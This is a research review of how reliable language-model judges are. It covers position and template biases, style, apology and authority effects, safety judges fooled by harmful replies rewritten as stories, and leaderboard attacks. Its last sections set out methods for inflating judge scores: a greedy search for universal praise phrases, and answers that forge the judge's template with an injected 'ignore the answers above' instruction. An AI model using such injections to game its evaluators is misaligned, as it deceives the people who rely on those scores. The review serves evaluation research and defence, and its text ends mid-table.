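Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated the two explanations by showing each answer with the list of scores in ten different orders. Five rotate the usual order (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five rotate the reverse order, so each score appears exactly twice in each position. A judge that responds only to the descriptions will choose each position 20% of the time, regardless of the answers' quality.

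The researchers tested six open-weight judges on four datasets. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the score listed first only 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. All the judges received the same templates, so no single order of scores will suit them all.

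Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options left the preference almost unchanged, and asking them to check the answer step by step reduced it by only 8%. Writing the descriptions as continuous prose instead of a list made it 21% stronger. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it the most, by about a third.

For five of the six judges, the preference for one place in the list was weakest on a three-point or five-point scale and stronger on scales with two or nine points. A coarser scale may therefore not stop a judge from favouring one place, even though it made verdicts look more stable in Bellibatlu and colleagues' test.

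Xu and colleagues' remedy is to average the scores from several orders. They compared the average over ten balanced orders with the average of ten runs in the usual order, so that both methods used the same number of calls. Balancing improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083, and had no clear effect in the other four. It mostly helped judges with a strong preference for one position.

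Ten random orders did about as well as balanced ones in 10 of the 12 combinations, so the orders do not have to be balanced exactly. Three balanced orders provided 70% of the improvement that ten did, and five provided 87%. Running the usual order ten times provided only 8%, since a judge at temperature 0 gives mostly the same output each time. A team on a limited budget should therefore use extra calls for different orders instead of repeats.

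The order also affects which answer wins. In the three datasets with four candidate answers per prompt, Xu and colleagues found that replacing the scores from the usual order with the balanced averages changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. These figures probably overstate real reversals, because four answers scored in whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often tie for first place, and averaging over ten orders breaks many of those ties.

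### The order of the criteria

Some templates ask the judge to score several criteria at once, such as a story's coherence, surprise and engagement. Xu and colleagues kept the scale fixed and changed the order of the criteria. Qwen3.5-9B's average score for engagement was 0.52 points above its overall average when engagement came first, and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

In 58 of the 60 combinations of six judges and ten criteria, a criterion's place in the list affected its score by more than chance would explain. The average gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring places ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80 points. These gaps are slightly inflated, because the highest and lowest of several averages differ partly by chance.

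One possible cause is that the judge writes its scores in the order of the list, so each score can influence the ones after it. Xu and colleagues did not test this. Averaging over different orders improved the correlation with human ratings in 6 of 12 combinations, and random orders again did about as well as balanced ones. Scoring each criterion in a separate call would avoid the problem, but a template with six criteria would need six calls.

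### Which answer comes first

Position bias is easier to measure in pairwise comparison because there are only two positions. The double-order check presents each pair in both orders and counts how often the judge chooses the same position both times, which means its two verdicts contradict each other.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, applied this check to 15 judges from 2024 or earlier, using MT-Bench and DevBench, a benchmark for software development. They also sent some of the prompts three times at temperature 1 to test whether noise could explain the contradictions. The table gives some of the MT-Bench results.

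| Judge | Average share of repeats giving the most common verdict | Same winner after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when it received the same prompt again, but it contradicted itself on 24% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Noise cannot explain that difference. The case is less clear for Claude 3 Haiku, whose most common verdict accounted for an average of 0.89 of its three tries. A judge that guessed at random would average 0.75, because with two options the most common verdict always accounts for at least two of the three tries.

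Position bias also depended on the task. Claude 3 Haiku named the same winner in both orders on only 23% of the DevBench pairs and strongly favoured the second answer. GPT-4o slightly favoured the first answer on both benchmarks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench and favoured the second answer on DevBench.

Shi and colleagues also report that judges are less consistent when two answers are close in quality, but their measurement partly guarantees this result. They define the quality gap as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and they count every contradictory pair as half a win for each side. If a judge is consistent on 60% of pairs, the other 40% add 20 points to each model's win rate. Each rate must then lie between 20% and 80%, so the gap cannot exceed 30 points, however different the answers are. The finding is still plausible, since even a slight preference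 for one position can change the verdict when the answers are close.

Norman and colleagues also found evidence that difficulty matters. In their tests of 16 judges in spring 2026, the median flip rate after swapping was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder items. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions and flipped less often on JudgeBench.

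Norman and colleagues also measured how far each judge's share of verdicts for the first answer was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was among the most repeatable judges, with a reliability of 0.992 on repeated prompts, so a test that only repeats prompts would have rated it excellent. Newer models were not always neutral. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, was 8.3 points from 50%, but the researchers had switched off its built-in reasoning.

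Picking the first answer close to 50% of the time doesn't rule out position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer on one fifth of the pairs and the second on another fifth can still pick the first answer exactly 50% of the time overall, but its verdict changes on 40% of the pairs when the answers are swapped. Reports on a judge therefore need to include this flip rate as well.

Flip rates were still high for some judges in other recent tests. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order of the summaries flipped 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports flip rates of 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for the older and smaller Llama 3 8B. A judge that guessed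 at random would contradict itself only half the time, so Llama's rate suggests a strong preference for one position.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls and does not show which answer is better when the verdicts conflict. The usual solution is to record a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. This keeps the order from deciding the winner, but it mixes pairs whose answers are equally good with pairs the judge could not assess. Letting the judge declare ties adds another kind of inconsistency, because the judge may call two answers equal in one order and prefer one of them in the other.

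### Whole templates compared with human labels

Real templates differ in many parts at once. Wei and colleagues collected templates that researchers used in papers from 2023 and 2024 to compare methods of training chatbots. They tested eight on pairs of summaries and ten on pairs of chatbot replies, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. Both the summary and chatbot datasets had 1,000 pairs, and people had already marked the better text in each pair.

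A judge was counted as right about a pair only if it chose the human favourite in both orders. Every combination of model and template scored below 70%, and several scored below 20%. These scores aren't comparable to ordinary accuracy, because random guessing would score 25% and always choosing the first answer would score 0%. A score below 20% therefore more likely reflects a strong position bias than a consistent disagreement with people.

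Wei and colleagues define position bias as the judge's accuracy when the human favourite comes first minus its accuracy when the favourite comes second. They also correct both figures for noise. If a judge's settled choice is right with probability p, and noise reverses that choice with probability q, then

observed accuracy = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

p = (observed accuracy − q) / (1 − 2q)

Correcting for noise at q = 0.03 raises the observed accuracies of 80% and 60% to 81.9% and 60.6%. The position bias rises from 20 points to 21.3, so this much noise hides only a little of the bias.

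The same model could favour the first answer under one template and the second under another. A team that changes the template therefore needs to measure the judge's position bias again before correcting for it.

The templates differ in accuracy partly because they pose somewhat different questions. Under one summary template, the judge chooses the text that covers the most important points without irrelevant detail. Under another, the judge chooses the better text and is warned not to be influenced by position or length. People might also answer these questions differently. Wei and colleagues' results show how much a comparison can depend on the choice among published templates, but they do not isolate template sensitivity in the strict sense.

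*A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) came closer to holding the question fixed. Arabzadeh and Clarke gave 15 researchers and 15 language models the same guidelines for judging whether a text is relevant to a search query. Each wrote three templates: one for a yes-or-no label, one for a score from 0 to 3, and one for choosing the more relevant of two texts. After removing unusable submissions, Arabzadeh and Clarke tested 72 of the 90 templates with three judges and compared the results with official human labels.

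The table gives GPT-4o's average agreement with those labels. The standard deviations, calculated from the published variances, show how much the agreement varied.

| Task and measure | Templates by language models: average | Standard deviation | Templates by people: average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (kappa) | 0.434 | 0.05 | 0.270 | 0.31 |
| Score from 0 to 3 (kappa) | 0.215 | 0.03 | 0.215 | 0.03 |
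| Better of two texts (share correct) | 0.849 | about 0.02 or less | 0.578 | 0.37 |

With templates written by people, the standard deviation on the yes-or-no task was larger than the average, so some templates must have worked far worse than others. The people who wrote them had all published research on information retrieval and had experience with language models, so expertise in the subject did not guarantee a template that worked well with a particular judge.

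Arabzadeh and Clarke write that scores from 0 to 3 were the most sensitive to the template. In their own results for templates written by people, however, these scores varied least with all three judges. That low variation does not prove that graded scoring is stable. Mistral 7B's average kappa on the task was close to zero, so changing the template could not reduce its agreement with people by much. The pairwise results also use a different measure, so the table does not establish which task is most sensitive.

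Templates written by language models gave higher average agreement in most cases and usually varied less. They also resembled one another more closely in vocabulary, which may explain much of their apparent stability. For scores from 0 to 3, UMBRELA was one of the most reliable templates with all three judges. It is an existing template modelled on one used for Microsoft's Bing search engine, and it splits relevance into narrower questions, such as how well a text matches the searcher's intent and how trustworthy it is. Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest that this leaves the judge less room to interpret "relevant" in its own way, though they did not test that explanation separately.

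## Style, padding and false authority in the answer being judged

Even with a fixed template, a judge's scores can change because the style of the answers has changed. A developer who is not trying to deceive the judge may train a chatbot to use bullet points because readers find them easier to follow, or to apologise more often because it sounds polite. If the judge responds to the bullet points or the apologies, the chatbot's score changes even though its answers are no better, worse or more harmful.

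Judges can learn to prefer certain styles because style often goes together with quality. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) point out in *Safer or Luckier?* that chatbots commonly apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, so an apology is a good clue that a reply is safe. A judge that relies on this clue will agree with people on most ordinary replies, but it will misjudge a reply that apologises and then gives the harmful information anyway.

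Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. Style bias is a preference for a particular tone or layout regardless of content. Authority bias is a preference for answers that cite an expert or a publication, whether or not the source supports the answer or even exists.

Testing for these biases is difficult, because a longer version may explain more, and an invented citation makes an answer less honest.

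### Longer answers, emotional answers and invented citations

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built CALM, a set of automated tests for twelve biases. These include length, emotional tone and authority, as well as position bias, a judge's preference for its own answers, and its tendency to follow a claimed majority opinion. Ye and colleagues credit an earlier paper, Guiming Chen and colleagues' *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), with showing that fabricated citations can make judges less accurate.

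In most of the tests, a judge compares two answers. A language model then edits one of them, for instance by lengthening it, giving it an emotional tone or adding an invented book reference, and the judge compares the pair again. The judge also compares the original pair a second time. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed with the edited answer minus the share that changed on repetition, in percentage points.

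| Judge | Longer answer | Emotional tone | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.8 | 19.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.5 | 33.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 29.9 | 13.8 |
| GLM-4 | 8.3 | 29.1 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.7 | 33.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 11.0 | 34.3 | 12.5 |

Emotional tone had by far the largest effect on five of the six judges, and it usually counted against the answer. That may not be a bias, since a human examiner might well mark down some of these answers too. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a statement about which of two decimals is larger comes with a lament about the cruelty of reality. CALM avoids human assessment to save money and remove subjectivity, so it can't show whether people would also have changed their verdicts.

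The citation results come from only 150 pairs, too few to distinguish GPT-4 Turbo's one-point result from zero. They also count changes in both directions, so they don't show how often a citation helped an answer. But Ye and colleagues describe cases in which a judge gave a fake citation as a reason for its choice. Invented web addresses had less effect than invented books or quotations.

Researchers still use these tests. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) applies nine of the twelve to models that generate many tokens in parallel instead of one at a time.

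### An apology in front of a harmful reply

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked 11 judges from 2024 or earlier which of two replies to a safety-related request was safer. In one test, they paired each reply with a modified copy of itself and let the judge declare a tie. The copy had an added apology, a fake source, a closing offer of further help, or longer wording with the same meaning. The researchers considered a tie the right verdict in every case. The score is the modified copy's wins minus its losses, ranging from +100 if it always won to −100 if it always lost.

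| Judge | Apology | Fake source | Longer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −10 | −25 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | −4 | −14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | −16 | −12 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | −19 | +8 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −48 | +8 |

Most judges called the reply safer when it began with an apology, even though the rest was unchanged. Fake sources generally counted against a reply, the opposite of authority bias. This may be because the researchers added the same source to every reply, so it often had little to do with the subject, whereas CALM's invented books were tailored to each answer.

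Comparing near-identical replies exaggerates these preferences, because even a slight preference can decide every comparison when nothing else differs. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also compared replies from different chatbots, modifying all the replies from one of them. Adding an apology changed that chatbot's win rate by at most 15 points, and adding a fake source changed it by at most 8. Longer wording changed it by no more than about 2 points, so length bias was small when the content stayed the same. In some earlier studies, the longer answers may also have been better, which complicates any attempt to adjust win rates for length.

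Larger judges agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same company, but they were not consistently less sensitive to these changes. A team that selects a judge only by its agreement with people could therefore choose one that is easily swayed by an apology.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes correcting such biases after the judge gives its verdict. It treats each bias as misplaced confidence about a group of answers, such as long ones, and adjusts the judge's probabilities for many groups at once.

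### Reasoning models and claims of expertise

A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, which might help it resist a false appeal to authority. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) suggests that such models are less influenced by an answer's length and position. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the effect of authority with ten-option multiple-choice questions. They added a statement that an authority supported a wrong option and measured how often the model still chose the right one. The table compares two models from the same developer, the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

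| Subject | V3 accuracy, before and after | R1 accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.60 → 0.33 | 0.94 → 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.51 → 0.20 | 0.91 → 0.78 |
| History | 0.67 → 0.49 | 0.69 → 0.52 |
| Psychology | 0.78 → 0.66 | 0.82 → 0.70 |

R1 lost far less accuracy than V3 in mathematics and chemistry, but about as much in history and psychology. This may be because reasoning helps mainly when the model can work out the answer itself. But choosing among ten options is more like taking an exam than grading, so a judge that compares two essays may behave differently.

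A second pair of models does not clearly support either view. R1-70B, a reasoning model built from Llama 3.3, lost 32 points in history, compared with 17 for Llama 3.3 itself. But R1-70B's results were erratic. Its accuracy on unmodified mathematics questions was 0.37 in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments and 0.57 in another.

The same problem affects one of the study's more surprising findings. On a set of chatbot answers, adding false authority to the worse answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.80. The 0.66 was probably unusually low, because GPT-4o scored between 0.76 and 0.80 on the same set without the false authority in the study's three other experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the citation prompts the judge to check the answer more closely.

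Reasoning may also introduce a weakness. Wang and colleagues found that models from the DeepSeek family chose the second of two answers more often when the answers were separated by a phrase that imitates a pause for thought. The phrase contains no argument, but it resembles text that often comes before the final answer in a reasoning model's own output.

### Harmful replies rewritten as stories

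A safety judge reads a request and a chatbot's reply and decides whether the reply is harmful. Developers use safety judges to test chatbots and to block harmful replies before users see them. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested whether a reply's style affects the verdicts of four open safety judges: WildGuard, ShieldGemma 9B, Llama Guard 3 8B and the judge released with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

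Eiras and colleagues took 50 harmful and 50 safe replies from a collection in which three people had labelled each reply. They had another language model, Mistral Nemo, rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story, with instructions to keep the meaning, keywords and information. They then had people label the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the originals for every list and story and for 99% of the news reports. This check, which CALM lacked, makes it much easier to attribute a changed verdict to the judge.

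In the table, "positive" means harmful.

| Judge | False negatives: original | List | News | Story | False positives: original | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

HarmBench's judge missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. It also raised fewer false alarms on safe replies in story form, so the story style made it less likely to call replies harmful, whether or not they were. The drop in false alarms partly offset the extra misses, so overall accuracy fell only from 83% to 75%.

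Lists had little effect. Stories had the opposite effect on Llama Guard 3, which raised a few more false alarms. Eiras and colleagues also altered replies deliberately to mislead the judges. WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four judges on the original replies, but it missed every harmful reply under at least one type of alteration.

### When a change of style looks like a fall in harm

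These error rates can make a chatbot appear safer when only its style has changed. Suppose 30% of its replies are harmful. The judge reports the harmful replies it catches plus the safe replies it wrongly flags:

reported harm = 0.30 × (1 − false negative rate) + 0.70 × false positive rate

If 30% of replies are truly harmful, HarmBench's error rates on the original replies give a reported harm rate of 0.30 × 0.88 + 0.70 × 0.22 = 41.8%. Its error rates on stories give 0.30 × 0.64 + 0.70 × 0.14 = 29.0%. If a chatbot switched to telling stories, its reported harm rate would therefore fall by almost a third, even if the true rate stayed at 30%.

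| Judge | Reported harm, original style | Reported harm, stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 41.8% | 29.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 22.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.2% | 42.0% |
| WildGuard | 37.8% | 30.6% |

Judged by Llama Guard 3, the same switch would appear to increase harm. A second judge can therefore reveal that something is wrong, but not which judge to trust.

HarmBench's figure for stories is close to the true rate only because its missed replies and false alarms happen to nearly cancel out when that rate is 30%.

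The usual correction for a judge's errors makes the estimate less accurate if the error rates come from replies in a different style. Correcting the 29.0% with HarmBench's original rates gives (0.290 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22 − 0.12), or 10.6%, about a third of the true figure. A team needs to measure the judge's error rates on replies in the style its chatbot uses, and again when that style changes.

There are only 50 harmful replies, so each one moves the false negative rate by two percentage points. Chance probably doesn't explain HarmBench's 12 additional misses, but it could explain WildGuard's five or Llama Guard 3's three additional false alarms. The human labels have limits too. A yes-or-no label can't record whether a story made dangerous instructions harder to follow, and Eiras and colleagues note that *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* found some of the same biases in people.

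All four judges date from 2024, but some are still in use. WildGuard is the main judge in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026).

### Larger tests of safety judges in 2026

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges, including HarmBench's and Llama Guard 3, with human labels on 6,642 replies from four chatbots. Most replies came from attacks designed to make the chatbots answer harmful requests. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were often right only about half the time. For requests with no attack, HarmBench's accuracy was 45% on one chatbot's replies and 58% on another's.

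These figures don't measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary traffic, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out most plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total, but they would be 22%, so the true share of false alarms is unclear.

The study nevertheless shows how judge errors can build up without anyone targeting the judge. One attack tries up to 10,000 slight variations of each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. The more variations it tries, the more likely the judge is to wrongly flag at least one harmless reply. In one comparison, this attack appeared to be the most successful, but it had the lowest success rate after correction for false alarms.

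Judges can also differ widely on the same replies. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety judges on about 35,000 Chinese replies to disguised harmful requests. The reference labels marked about 20% of the replies as harmful. WildGuard flagged 23% of these, Llama Guard 4 flagged 43%, and the best judge, YuFeng-XGuard, flagged 64%. With false alarms included, the measured harm rate would be about 7% using WildGuard and about 64% using PolyGuard.

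Format was part of the problem, as all seven judges caught fewer harmful replies when the requests involved acrostics, in which the first letters or characters of the lines spell out a message. The language and the safety policy may also have put some judges at a disadvantage. The reference labels came mostly from other language models, and experts checked only a sample.

### Rewording the safety policy

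A safety judge's template usually contains a policy that defines what counts as unsafe, and the policy's wording can also change how much harm the judge reports. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the policy and had judges assess the same records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Three annotators all had to agree that each rewording preserved the policy's meaning, including its scope, exceptions and strictness.

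Like Bellibatlu and colleagues, Weng and colleagues subtracted each judge's noise. They measured this noise, which they call jitter, by running the same prompt three times at temperature 0.

| Judge | Jitter | Additional flips after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

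Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4 mini would look very sensitive to wording, even though most of its changes were noise. Other recent judges are similarly noisy. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), nine of them changed an average of 2% to 9% of their verdicts after trivial changes to the prompt, and about 20% after a follow-up message claimed that an expert disagreed.

Moving the policy's exceptions from the middle of the text to the beginning flipped an additional 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, and restructuring the sentences flipped an additional 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Gemini often returned output the program could not read, and the table excludes those cases.

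In tests by Weng and colleagues, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the judges' verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. That is far more than any meaningless rewording changed, so the figures don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to such rewording as to real changes in policy.

Weng and colleagues rate GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge in the study, as fragile, partly because 31% of its flips came on clear-cut cases under policies with the same meaning. But it flipped no more often under a reworded policy than under an identical one, so those flips are probably run-to-run jitter.

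## Attacks on leaderboards: universal phrases and answers that imitate the template

A developer who knows that wording can sway a judge may exploit this to raise a new model's leaderboard rank, because a high rank brings publicity. Security researchers describe such an attack with a threat model, which states what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success.

An attacker on a leaderboard normally controls only one model's answers, not the judge, the template or the competing answers. The attacker may add a few words to an answer, change its style or replace the whole text.

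An attacker who has the judge's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, can calculate which change to an answer would affect the verdict most. Without the weights, an attacker may still be able to send answers to the judge and see the results. Failing that, the attacker can develop the attack on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that the real judge has the same weakness. Studies tend to assume that the attacker has read the judge's template, because benchmarks usually publish their templates.

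Three studies from 2024 differ in how much access the attacker had to the judge. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) developed their attack on a surrogate model in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) queried the judge itself in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used the judge's weights in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*.

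| Study | What the attacker changes | What the attacker uses | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | Adds up to four words to any answer | A small surrogate model | A better rank among the candidates |
| Zheng, Pang and colleagues | Gives the same irrelevant answer to every question | The template and the judge's probabilities | A high score on a whole benchmark |
| Shi, Yuan and colleagues | Adds 20 tokens to the answer to one question | The template and the judge's weights | The judge picks that answer as the best |

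### Building a universal attack phrase

A universal attack phrase is one short string that raises the score of almost any text to which it is added. It suits an attacker who has many answers to submit, because one search serves them all. If δ is the phrase and x is a text, the search looks for

δ* = the phrase that gives the highest average score(x + δ) over many texts x

There are far too many four-word combinations to try them all, so Raina and colleagues built the phrase one word at a time. Their program tried each word in a large English word list by adding it to a sample of texts, and kept the word that gave the highest average score. It then repeated this for the second, third and fourth words. This greedy search takes the best next word at each step, so it can miss a better phrase that starts with a weaker word.

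The program multiplied each possible score by the probability the judge gave it and added up the results, instead of using the judge's whole-number score. If a judge gives 3 a probability of 0.6 and 4 a probability of 0.4, the score is 3.4. The search can therefore detect a word that makes a 4 slightly more likely, even if the judge would still answer 3.

The surrogate was FlanT5-xl, a model from 2022 with 3 billion parameters. The researchers found the phrases using 40 summaries from SummEval and 24 chatbot replies from TopicalChat, and tested them on other passages and conversations. They then added the same phrases to texts graded by Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. Most of the phrases that raised pointwise scores were strings of rare words of praise.

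The table gives average scores for overall quality on a scale of 1 to 5, before and after the four-word phrase.

| Judge | Summaries | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (surrogate) | 3.73 → 4.74 | 2.93 → 4.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.74 → 4.44 | 2.32 → 3.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 → 1.83 | 1.57 → 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 → 3.52 | 2.57 → 2.36 |

The phrases worked very well on the surrogate and fairly well on Llama 2. They had almost no effect on Mistral and slightly lowered GPT-3.5's scores. Mistral's result on summaries is weak evidence of robustness, because its scores there barely correlated with human ratings (0.10). On replies the correlation was 0.52, and the phrases still had almost no effect.

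The attack transferred much better when the judge rated a narrower quality, how well a reply continued the conversation. The four-word phrase for this quality raised Mistral's average score from 2.01 to 3.27 and GPT-3.5's from 3.02 to 4.32. A single word raised GPT-3.5's average even more, to 4.85. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases fit the surrogate's peculiarities too closely. GPT-3.5's scores for overall reply quality followed the same pattern, rising to 3.61 with three words and falling below their starting point with the fourth.

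The paper reports identical continuity figures for FlanT5 and GPT-3.5, so one set must be a mistake. The figures are probably GPT-3.5's, because each could be an average of whole-number scores over the 48 test conversations, and GPT-3.5 was the only judge that gave whole-number scores.

On a leaderboard, rank matters more than closeness to the maximum score, so a modest rise can be enough to win. Llama 2 gave the six unmodified replies to each conversation similar scores, averaging between 2.27 and 2.46. An attacked reply averaged only 3.09, but its average rank improved from 3.5 to 1.09, so it nearly always came first.

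The paper's tables support the conclusion that a phrase learned on a small model sometimes transfers, depending on the judge and on the quality being rated. They contradict the stronger claim in the paper's summary that the transferred phrases produce maximum scores whatever the text. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) repeat that claim for Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of attacks on judges.

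### Why pairwise choices were harder to influence

Raina and colleagues also searched for phrases that would make FlanT5 prefer a text in pairwise comparison. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. The table compares the average rank of an attacked text under the two methods.

| Task | No phrase | Pointwise, four words | Pairwise, four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall (16 candidates) | 8.50 | 1.03 | 7.96 |
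| Summaries, consistency (16 candidates) | 8.50 | 1.71 | 6.32 |
| Replies, overall (6 candidates) | 3.50 | 1.07 | 3.16 |

FlanT5's greater accuracy when comparing texts can explain at most part of the gap in ranks. For summaries, its correlation with human ratings was 0.55 in pairwise comparison and 0.25 in pointwise scoring. But for replies the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.39 and 0.36, and the gap in ranks was just as striking.

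The researchers suggest that pairwise comparison is harder to attack because the phrase must make the attacked text look better than any normal text it is compared with. In pointwise scoring, the phrase only has to push the judge towards a 5.

They also proposed and tested a second reason. The phrase has to make the judge more likely to answer "A" when the attacked text comes first, and less likely to when it comes second. A phrase that only pushes the judge towards one letter therefore helps the attacked text in one order and hurts it in the other.

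If these opposing goals explained the resistance, an attack on one fixed order should work much better. The researchers therefore repeated the search with the attacked summary always in first place. The best phrase raised its chance of winning by 8.5 percentage points, from 41.5% to 50.0%. With the attacked summary always in second place, the gain was 4.2 points. The best phrase in the original test, which used both orders, had gained 4.5 points. The average rank never got better than 6.17 out of 16, far from the pointwise result of 1.03. Opposing goals may contribute a little, but most of the resistance remains unexplained.

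This resistance to short universal phrases does not make pairwise judges safe in general. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive language in wrong solutions from six mathematics benchmarks raised judges' scores by up to 8% on average, and that pairwise comparison was susceptible too. The other two attacks from 2024 also succeeded against pairwise judges.

### Answers that imitate the template

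Zheng, Pang and colleagues attacked three popular benchmarks with a null model, a program that returns the same irrelevant answer to every question. A person would never prefer such an answer to a real one, so any win shows a fault in the evaluation.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions and compares each answer with a reference answer from GPT-4. Arena-Hard-Auto makes similar comparisons on 500 prompts. On MT-Bench, where the judge gave pointwise scores, the researchers used only the first part of each question. The judge for all three benchmarks was GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023.

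They first had ChatGPT write persuasive answers, which claimed, for example, to meet all the grading criteria. These won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The judge apparently treated them as very bad answers to the questions.

The null model's next answer copied the layout of AlpacaEval's judge template, which puts the instruction and the two answers in labelled fields. It contained text that looked like the end of its field, followed by a forged instruction to produce no output and a forged pair of empty answers. It also told the judge to ignore the real answers above.

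The trick works because only headings, quotation marks and brackets mark where an answer begins and ends, and an answer can contain all of these. The judge then treats part of the answer as part of its instructions. Persuasive answers failed because their arguments for a high grade stayed inside the answer field, while the forged layout changed which question and answers the judge seemed to be comparing.

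Less complete imitations did worse, which supports this explanation. Two simpler versions had length-controlled win rates of 16.9% and 38.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 76.8% for the full version.

### How the cheat survived both orders

Swapping the order of the two answers should expose a cheat that works in only one position. Zheng, Pang and colleagues designed theirs to win in both positions, for a different reason in each.

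When the null model's answer came second, the forged section gave the judge two empty answers to compare. Because the answers were identical, the judge tended to choose the one listed first. The forged section listed the null model's label first, so this position bias favored the null model.

When the null model's answer came first, the real competing answer appeared after the forged section. The prompt then seemed to contain an instruction to produce nothing, an empty answer from the null model, and a long answer from its competitor. The long answer appeared to disobey the instruction, so the judge preferred the empty one. Running both orders can correct for an ordinary preference for one position, but here the judge wrongly chose the null model both times.

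### Improving the answer by random search

The researchers then added a string of tokens before the forged section and improved it by random search. Each step replaced one token at random and kept the change if it did not increase the total loss

Σⱼ −log P(the judge picks the null model on instruction j)

The loss falls as the judge becomes more likely to pick the null model. For AlpacaEval 2.0, the search took 384 steps and needed the judge's probabilities but not its weights. It used ten instructions from a separate public collection, so keeping a benchmark's questions secret would not have prevented it.

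The table compares the results with the best scores by real models that the benchmarks had verified before October 2024.

| Entry | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
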